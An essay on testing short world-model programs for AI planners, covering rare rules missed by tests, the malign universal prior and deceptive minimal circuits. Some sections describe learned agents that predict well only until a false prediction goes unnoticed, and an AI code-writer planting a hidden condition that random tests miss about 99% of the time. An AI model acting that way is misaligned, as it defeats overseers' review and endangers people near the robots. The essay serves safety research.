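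To separate the effects of length and legibility, the experiment needs at least four versions of each model, with a short and a long version in a familiar style and the same in an obscure style. A neural network that reviewers can run but not read would serve as a baseline. Each reviewer should also predict a few outputs by hand, to test whether the people who understand a model best are the ones who find its faults. The apartment experiments give some reason to doubt that they are.

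The cost would be manageable. If 40% of reviewers find a fault in one version and 60% find it in another, an experiment needs nearly 100 reviewers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Five versions would take about 500 people, fewer than half the number in the first apartment experiment. They would need to read code, though, and would cost more to hire. Half of them could work with an AI reviewer, but detecting a difference of that size within each half would take twice as many people.

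## What could a careful reviewer still miss?

An experiment with planted faults measures how well reviewers find errors that the experimenters already know about. Real models can also have faults that nobody has thought of, and engineers mostly rely on tests to catch those. But tests tend to miss rules that rarely apply, even when those rules are very important. Some AI safety researchers also worry that a short program could contain something dangerous that reviewers can't see by reading its code.

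### A program that passes its test and still loses

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Javier Aguilar Martín tests programs for a chess-like game on a 5-by-5 board. A player wins by capturing the other side's general. If neither general has been captured after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This tiebreak decides only about 2.5% of games between players who move at random, because most of those games end much earlier. Players who plan ahead reach move 100 in 28% to 43% of games, depending on the measurement.

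Aguilar Martín wrote a version of the game's program that left out the tiebreak and scored games that it would have decided as draws. The program predicted every transition correctly on random games in which the tiebreak never came up, and it was right about at least 98% of the states that a planner visited. Yet a planner using it scored only 40.4% against an opponent with the complete rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both sides had the complete rules, the score was 49.5%. The difference of 9.1 points, measured over 4,800 games, is too large to put down to chance.

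The fault is hard to see in the accuracy figure because late positions with unequal pieces make up less than 1% of the states a planner visits. But a planner that predicts a draw at move 100 assigns no value to protecting its pieces, and it can lose the game as a result.

Aguilar Martín then had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, write the program 20 times from rules that omitted the tiebreak. Nine of the programs passed their test, and in all nine cases the tiebreak had decided none of the sample games. Those nine scored 34.5%, compared with 49.9% for the complete rules in the same runs. They probably lost more often than the hand-written version because they contained other small mistakes. All 20 programs written from the complete rules passed, and they scored 47.1%.

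### How often a test misses a rule

Let r be the share of random games in which the missing rule has a visible effect. Aguilar Martín calls r the rule's rarity, although a rarer rule has a smaller r. One random game fails to reveal the rule with probability 1 − r, so N independent games all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − r)^N. Multiplying this by the play cost gives the expected loss from an omission that the test might miss:

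danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N

With a play cost of 0.091 and r = 2.5%, a test of 20 games leaves a danger of 0.091 × 0.60, or about 0.055. A test of 100 games reduces it to about 0.007. Rarer rules need much longer tests, as the table shows for the same play cost.

| Rarity r | 20 games | 100 games | 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.055 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.033 |
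| 0.01% | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.082 |

An engineer can use the formula to decide how long a test should be, but not to find out how safe a particular model is, because nobody can measure r for a rule they don't know about.

The formula also depends on someone repairing any omission the test reveals. The GPT-5.4 models often couldn't. Aguilar Martín gave them the incomplete rules, 54 real transitions that showed the tiebreak, and 12 rounds of correction. Their programs stayed at 95.9% accuracy and never included the tiebreak. In 12 further attempts, the error messages printed the correct score beside the program's wrong one, but no program included it. When he stated the rule in words, the model coded it correctly on the first try. Agents that play ARC-AGI-3 infer unstated rules, so stronger systems may well overcome this weakness.

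If a rule never shows up in the log, programs with and without it fit the records equally well, so improving the language model would not help. Aguilar Martín notes that any preference between them has to come from the specification, a prior, or a tie-break such as description length. Description length would favour the program without the rule, because it is shorter.

### Wrong beliefs about what is hidden

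Testing transitions can also leave part of a program unchecked. When players can't see everything, the program needs functions for what each player sees and can infer, as well as one for how the state changes. A transition record lists only the full state, the action and the next state, so a program can pass the test even if its functions for seeing and inferring are wrong.

Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of noughts and crosses in which neither player can see the centre square. When he left that detail out of the instructions, the program the language model wrote got every transition right. But it was right about what the players see only 2% of the time, and about what they can infer only 18% of the time. A warehouse model could have the same fault if it moved boxes correctly but let the robot see around shelves. A planner using that model would then produce plans that depend on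 the robot detecting people it can't see.

Engineers can test the inference function separately, but random play may never reach the states where it matters. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show this. Each of the two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. For eight rounds, each must make the one move that is safe for their type, and any other move loses at once. A player's moves therefore reveal their type to an opponent who reasons correctly. In the last round, each player guesses the other's type, and a player wins by being the only one to guess right.

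Aguilar Martín wrote a program that infers the opponent's type correctly until the last round, when it reverses the inference. Random games rarely reach that round, since two players who move at random both survive to it in only one game in 65,536. The program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games. It then lost all 1,200 games against an opponent with correct inference, whereas two players with correct inference always draw.

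Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault. The planner used the true rules, so it survived to the last round, where the faulty program failed four checks. A systematic search of the true game also found the fault, after 17 states. That search was quick because every unsafe move in Beacon ends the game, but in most games the number of states to search grows exponentially.

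These experiments show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. Aguilar Martín wrote by hand the faulty Beacon program and the one that scored 40.4%, and he chose the tiebreak because it was rare and important. Language models wrote the programs in the 20-attempt experiment, the repair attempts and the noughts and crosses test. In three other small games where the language models had the complete rules, he found no program that passed its test and then failed noticeably on the states a planner visited.

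### Frequent rules and important rules

Short programs do have one advantage in testing. There are few of them, so a wrong one is unlikely to pass a long test by luck. One of Aguilar Martín's theorems puts a number on this. With 95% confidence, every program of at most ℓ bits that passes a test of N random games makes an error in at most this share of such games:

((ℓ + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / N

He proves it for functions that infer hidden states, but the same reasoning works for transitions. To bring the share below 1%, a 200-bit program needs about 14,200 games, and the 2,800-bit warehouse function needs about 194,000. An engineer can get the same assurance for a program of any length from only 300 games, as long as they draw those games after finishing the program. Either way, the guarantee covers random play, and a planner may choose actions that lead directly to states that random play almost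 never reaches.

MDL also does not account for how serious an error is. In the log of 1,000 transitions, it dropped a 150-bit rule because listing the four errors that the rule would have prevented took only 46.5 bits. The figures would be the same whether those errors were scratched boxes or collisions with people, because the number of bits a rule saves depends on how often it applies in the log.

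An engineer could correct for this by multiplying the bits for each exception by a weight that reflects the harm. In this example, MDL keeps the rule if the weight is above 3.2. With a weight of 13, a single exception would justify the rule, so one sensor error that looks like a collision could add a false rule to the model. The weighted total is also no longer the length of a real message, so it loses its link to probability. Weighting doesn't help with a hazard that is absent from the log, because there are no exceptions to multiply.

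A second remedy is to test the model where the planner uses it. Aguilar Martín proves that the play cost can't exceed the probability that the planner consults the faulty part of the model at least once in a game. For the warehouse, an engineer could record every state the planner considers while choosing routes and check the model's predictions there. Those states would soon include loaded trips from an odd charge. Aguilar Martín had the true rules of his games to supply the right answers, but in a warehouse someone has to try the situation on the real robot, which is slow and sometimes dangerous.

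Writing known rules into the specification is the most reliable remedy, judging by how easily the language model coded the tiebreak once it had the rule in words. In MDL terms, the sender and receiver already share such a rule, so the search cannot shorten the message by dropping it. A safety officer can protect the rule that people walk through the aisles by stating it, even if no people appear in the log. For rules that no one knows, the main protection left is a monitor that stops the robot when an observation contradicts the model. The monitor would catch a missing rule the first time the rule applies, which may be too late if the contradicting observation is a collision.

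### Could a short program contain an agent?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for the case where a learned model is itself an optimiser. Such a model would search for outputs that serve some objective of its own. It might predict well only as long as doing so served that objective.

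In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this problem affects Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that averages over all programs and gives short ones more weight. Researchers call its weighting the universal prior, and Christiano's claim is that this prior is "malign". Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, lays out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Some very short programs simulate entire universes. The universal prior ignores running time, so they count as simple even if they take an astronomical number of steps.
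2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes. Its members discover that their physics is simple, and conclude that someone elsewhere who uses the universal prior would give their universe a lot of weight.
3. They work out which feature of their universe such a predictor might read as output, for example the state of one particular cell, and use it to spell out correct predictions.
4. When the predictor's user faces an important decision, they send a false prediction that leads to an outcome they want.

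The intention to deceive adds nothing to the program's length because it isn't written in the code and arises only when the program runs. A reader could understand every rule of the simulated universe and still not predict that intention, much as someone can read a busy beaver machine's transition table without learning how long the machine will run.

An honest program doesn't have to simulate another universe, but it could still be longer than one that does, because describing our universe and then picking out one particular camera or keyboard in it also takes many bits. The simulated beings can concentrate on predictors that face important decisions and use a version of the prior that favours their universe. Xu roughly guesses that this gives them an advantage of a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits. He estimates that a suitable universe takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe. The low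 end assumes that a starting pattern of 8 by 8 cells in the Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, could lead to intelligent life, which nobody has shown.

Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers have to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to type out `exec`, a command that runs text as code, and then write the rest in ordinary Python. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them. A restricted reference language therefore protects reviewers only if its programs can't run code written in another language.

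### Replies to the argument

In an exchange with Christiano under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen objected that the simulated beings cannot learn which feature of their universe the predictor reads, because nothing they can observe depends on it. Intelligence and effort would therefore not improve their guesses. Christiano answered that they could write the same message in many simple places at once. In his view, a simple program only has to be more likely to read their message than to read an arbitrary camera on Earth, which is also very unlikely.

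The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside one of its programs cannot calculate what a predictor that uses it will do. A commenter replied that the beings need only a method more efficient than the predictor's own, and that different methods for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

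Cole Wyeth, a critic of Ruthenis's agenda, used to reject the malign prior argument but partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer inside the universe is doing the predicting, so it needs bits to specify that its data come from a robot's sensors and not from, say, the middle of a star. A theory in which simulated beings target decision makers already implies most of that information. Wyeth still thinks the argument requires a lot. The other universe has to be simple, evolve life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and that life has to care about influencing other mathematically possible universes. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

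One reader suggested limiting the length and running time of the programs, which makes the predictor computable and still limits its total prediction loss. Another reader replied that a limit on total loss doesn't rule out a few false predictions at carefully chosen moments. The predictor loses 6.6 bits each time it gives only a 1% probability to what really happens, so a limit of 350 bits allows about 50 such errors and doesn't restrict when they occur. The danger formula describes a similar failure, in which a good average hides a few serious errors, except that nobody chose the timing of the missing tiebreak.

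### Does limiting computation help?

Christiano attributes the problem in Solomonoff induction to "too much compute", so penalising computation might remove it. In *Open question* (2018), he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his word for an agent that predicts well only because doing so suits its goals. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates that each do one operation, so a small circuit does little computation. Circuit size differs from description length because a short program with a long loop can correspond to an enormous circuit.

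His intuition was that the smallest circuit would be safe. A daemon uses some of its gates to work out whether it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could leave those gates out and just predict.

Readers soon pointed out that some tasks call for an agent. For example, even the smallest circuit that predicts a planning opponent may have to reproduce the planning. Evan Hubinger gave a more general, conditional answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). If machine learning is the fastest way to solve some natural tasks, and the learning produces deceptive behaviour in one of them, then there is also some natural task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively. Christiano later called this a "reasonably convincing negative answer". He still hoped that the preference for small circuits was not itself to blame, in which case applying the same preference to the learning inside the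 circuit might make it safe.

The discussion also distinguished two kinds of agent. One pursues something that merely went together with good predictions during training, and engineers can often expose it by testing a wider range of situations. The other predicts well in order to survive, and it is much harder to catch because it has a reason to wait until nobody would notice a false prediction.

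### Agents inside Ruthenis's models

Under the definition in Ruthenis's *Research Agenda*, a safe world model must not create superintelligent agents within its simulations, and the process that builds it must not develop goals. One commenter doubted that this is possible, because agents shape so much of the world that an accurate model has to include them. The commenter added that some of these agents might suspect that they are in a simulation and try to influence the people running it.

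Ruthenis's first answer was to leave agents out of the data. A model of biology or physics, for instance, might be enough to develop new medical treatments. He also expects the model to work with abstractions, so it could predict the result of a process without simulating each agent, as a mathematician can write sin x instead of adding up an infinite series. Finally, he argued that an agent's escape would be a kind of modelling error, so a process powerful enough to correct other errors should correct this one too.

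The commenter replied that agents leave traces even in physical and biological data, because people choose what to observe, and that removing every trace would make the model unreliable. Ruthenis agreed about the traces. He had considered adding synthetic data to hide them, but thought this probably wouldn't work for physics or biology.

Ruthenis's last argument is the weakest of the three. A process that improves a model by reducing its average error does little to correct an error that almost never occurs, however serious it is. Ruthenis also considers whether hostile agents in a model could manipulate the people who read it. If they could, he concedes, people could no longer establish that the model is safe by reading it before they run it.

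### What applies to the models built so far

Nearly all of the small models built so far could pass their tests and still be wrong, because engineers choose or accept them using sampled or recorded data. The more exotic hazards don't apply to these models. The warehouse function performs a few operations and stops, and a formula from symbolic regression has no loops or memory, so it cannot search for anything. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and none of the systems that write world models looks for the smallest circuit. PoE-World's 4,000 lines could in principle contain a search, but they consist of small, narrow functions. For larger programs, engineers could keep these hazards unlikely by limiting loops and running time and banning commands such as `exec`.

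A more practical worry is that the language model that writes the code could plant a condition that makes the warehouse function ignore a shelf for one particular position, charge, load and direction. That is one of 80,800 combinations of state and action, so a test of 1,000 random combinations would miss it about 99% of the time. A reviewer would probably notice the odd condition in a ten-line function, but might not in 4,000 lines. Choosing the shortest program would help, because the condition adds length without explaining anything in the log. But it would also remove a correct rule about an accident that hasn't happened yet, for the same reason.
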